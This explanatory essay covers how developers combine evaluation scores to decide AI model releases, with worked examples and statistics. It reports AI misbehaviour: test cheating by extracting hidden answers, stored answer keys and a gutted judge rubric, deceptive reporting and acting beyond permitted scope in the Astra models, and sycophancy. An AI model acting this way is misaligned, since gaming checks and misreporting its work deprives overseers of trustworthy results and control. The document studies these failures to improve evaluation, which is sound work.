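Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Ratings from other people could be a useful check, but a stranger may not know enough about a user's situation to tell good advice from bad.

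Lambert also asks whether the new version might have been a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, the favourable averages were correct, and the question is whether OpenAI should have based the launch decision on an average.

### Four ways to combine the results

Suppose a developer has a chatbot that gives home repair advice. An LLM judge checks the old and new versions on 500 conversations for each of four criteria. The last criterion covers conversations in which the user believes something dangerous, for example that a wire is safe to touch.

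| Criterion | Weight | Minimum | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Solves the problem | 40% | 75% | 78% | 85% |
| Gets the facts right | 30% | 85% | 90% | 91% |
| Explains clearly | 20% | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Corrects a dangerous belief | 10% | 90% | 94% | 86% |
| Weighted average | | | 84.0% | 87.9% |

With a **weighted average**, the developer releases the new version because its score is 3.9 points higher. If the other three criteria kept their relative weights, the last one would need about 40% of the total weight for its 8-point drop to cancel out their gains. Choosing the weights is a value judgment, as is assigning points in HealthBench's rubrics.

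With a **minimum standard for each criterion**, the developer keeps the old version because 86% is below the required 90%, and good results on other criteria can't make up for that. But a minimum allows any decline that stays above it. If the minimum had been 85%, the new version would have passed even though it missed more than twice as many dangerous beliefs as the old one.

A **veto** lets one result or one person block a release regardless of everything else. The developer could decide in advance that any clear decline on the last criterion blocks the release, which would also keep the old version in place. Expert testers with a veto could have stopped the GPT-4o update. But the more people and criteria can block a release, the more often a false alarm will block a good update.

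With **human review of flagged cases**, the judge's verdicts only determine which answers people read. The judge failed 70 of the new version's answers on the last criterion and 30 of the old version's. Suppose reviewers find that 20 of the 70 and 10 of the 30 were acceptable. The new version then has 50 confirmed failures and the old version has 20, so the decline is real. Reviewers might also notice that 35 of the 50 come from conversations in which the user claims to have switched off the power, so the developer would know what to fix. They would also need to read a sample of the answers that passed.

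These methods work well together. A developer could set minimums for the serious criteria, have people review any whose scores decline, and use the average only to choose between versions that pass. Fixing the weights and minimums before seeing the results helps prevent someone who wants to release the model from choosing whichever rule allows it.

### When a difference is too small to act on

The new version's one-point gain in factual accuracy could be due to chance. With 500 conversations per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of more than two points to a gain of more than four. The 8-point drop on dangerous beliefs has a similar margin, 3.7 points, and is clearly more than chance. These margins account only for the random choice of test conversations, not for the judge's errors.

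Serious failures are often rare, so a developer may have far fewer test cases for them. If only 50 conversations per version involved a dangerous belief, the same drop would mean 43 successes instead of 47, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The developer couldn't tell whether the new version was worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that nothing had changed.

The developer can ignore such a difference or collect more data if the criterion is an ordinary one, but for a serious criterion it is safer to require evidence that the new version isn't much worse. If both versions really corrected 94% of dangerous beliefs, the developer would need about 1,100 conversations per version to bring the margin down to 2 points. Testing both versions on the same conversations could reduce that number.

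Checking more criteria makes false alarms more likely. If a developer compares two equally good versions on 20 independent criteria, and the test wrongly reports a decline 5% of the time on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A developer who tracks hundreds of signals therefore can't reasonably block a release whenever one of them drops. It makes more sense to let only a few serious criteria block a release, and to repeat the test on new conversations when any other criterion seems to decline.

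### One set of runs, three estimates

A decision can also depend on how evaluators score a single kind of behaviour, as METR (2026), an independent tester of AI models, found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

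Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
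| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if evaluators exclude the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore within the agent's time horizon under the second and third rules, but not under the first.

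Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test. Leaving out the attempts works only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, but it may have cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

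The choice also affects how models rank. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would probably be ahead of both, although a fair comparison would have to count cheating the same way for all three models.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It therefore judged that Sol had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A single score mixes what a model can do with whether it follows the rules, so a developer who has to act on results like these can report the cheating rate separately and set a maximum for it.

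### GPT-6.1 Astra: good results that didn't outweigh bad ones

In September 2026, OpenAI again had a model that was better in some ways and worse in others, and this time it cancelled the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model, planned for October, behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

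Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. These criteria can conflict, because an agent that keeps going past obstacles may also ignore one that someone put there on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was hard to find. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the gains were not enough, because the model missed the standard for staying within scope and for telling users clearly what it had done.

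This looks like a minimum standard for each criterion, as OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o rollback. OpenAI could apply one because it now measured the behaviour in question. With the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, it had introduced a new suite of alignment evaluations that covered staying within authorized scope. In April 2025 it had only the impressions of a few testers. The stakes also differed, since by the later decision OpenAI was already dealing with several incidents in which its agents had broken into outside systems or bypassed restrictions.

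OpenAI's next release makes the standard harder to interpret. On 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may have been better than GPT-6.1 and still slightly worse than GPT-6, which a minimum standard would allow. The news reports give neither GPT-6.1's scores nor the required level, so they don't show whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times.

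### Prompt changes guided by a judge

Developers make smaller decisions of this kind every time they change a prompt. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested general-purpose additions to prompts with two small open models. Stricter output-format instructions helped both models extract structured data. But with generic rules added to the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5 correctly answered from supplied documents and cited them in 9 of 30 cases, down from 26. A developer who tested only data extraction would have missed the drop.

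Commey recommends running a fixed set of 50 to 200 test cases after every change and having people label a sample to check the LLM judge. Such a set can reveal a collapse like Qwen's but not a small decline. With 100 cases and a pass rate of about 90%, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Some developers automate the whole process by having one model rewrite the prompt and keep whichever version scores best. Optimizing a system against its judge can raise the system's scores without improving its quality. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several failures from months of running such loops, mostly on legal documents. In one, agents found stored answer keys and passed 100% of their tests, although their real pass rate was 68%.

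In another case, a model was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. The model replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned no usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program adopted the placeholder.

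In Wahi's remedy, simple programs check each proposed change before an LLM judge sees it, and the judge can't overrule a rejection. If both approve the change, the system applies it, reruns the tests, and keeps it only if the pass rate hasn't fallen. Wahi also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so any agent with a perfect score must have cheated.

The last step still relies on an average, so a change that fixes three trivial cases and breaks one serious case raises the pass rate. Wahi's evidence is also limited, because he reports single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, and for 39 of the 54 code collections, the reference ratings came from a model that he had tuned to match human experts.

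### A corrected estimate and an A/B test

Researchers rarely check whether a judge's scores predict what happens after release. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes one such check on a search engine in commercial use. The goal was to choose among the existing version and two new ones, based on the share of relevant results among the first few that each returned. Experts spent two hours producing 100 labels, and an LLM judge supplied 8,400 more.

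The judge's scores alone couldn't separate the three versions, but after correction with the human labels, they ranked both new versions above the existing one. An A/B test confirmed the order, and the best version raised daily sales by 4.07%.

Divekar explains that the judge overrated all three versions by similar amounts. That can't be the full explanation, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between versions. The judge may also have shrunk those differences, as inaccurate judges often do.

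On a public set of shopping searches, Divekar found that adding 60,000 verdicts from an LLM judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, to 30 human labels reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as 18 more human labels would have. Using 3,000 searches instead of 60,000 gave nearly the same result, so a developer can save most of the cost of the judge.

The commercial test is encouraging, but it is a single case. A random ranking of the three versions would be right one time in six, and Divekar doesn't report margins of error for the three corrected scores. Sales are also a direct goal of an online shop's search engine, whereas a thumbs-up doesn't show whether ChatGPT's advice about a personal problem was good.
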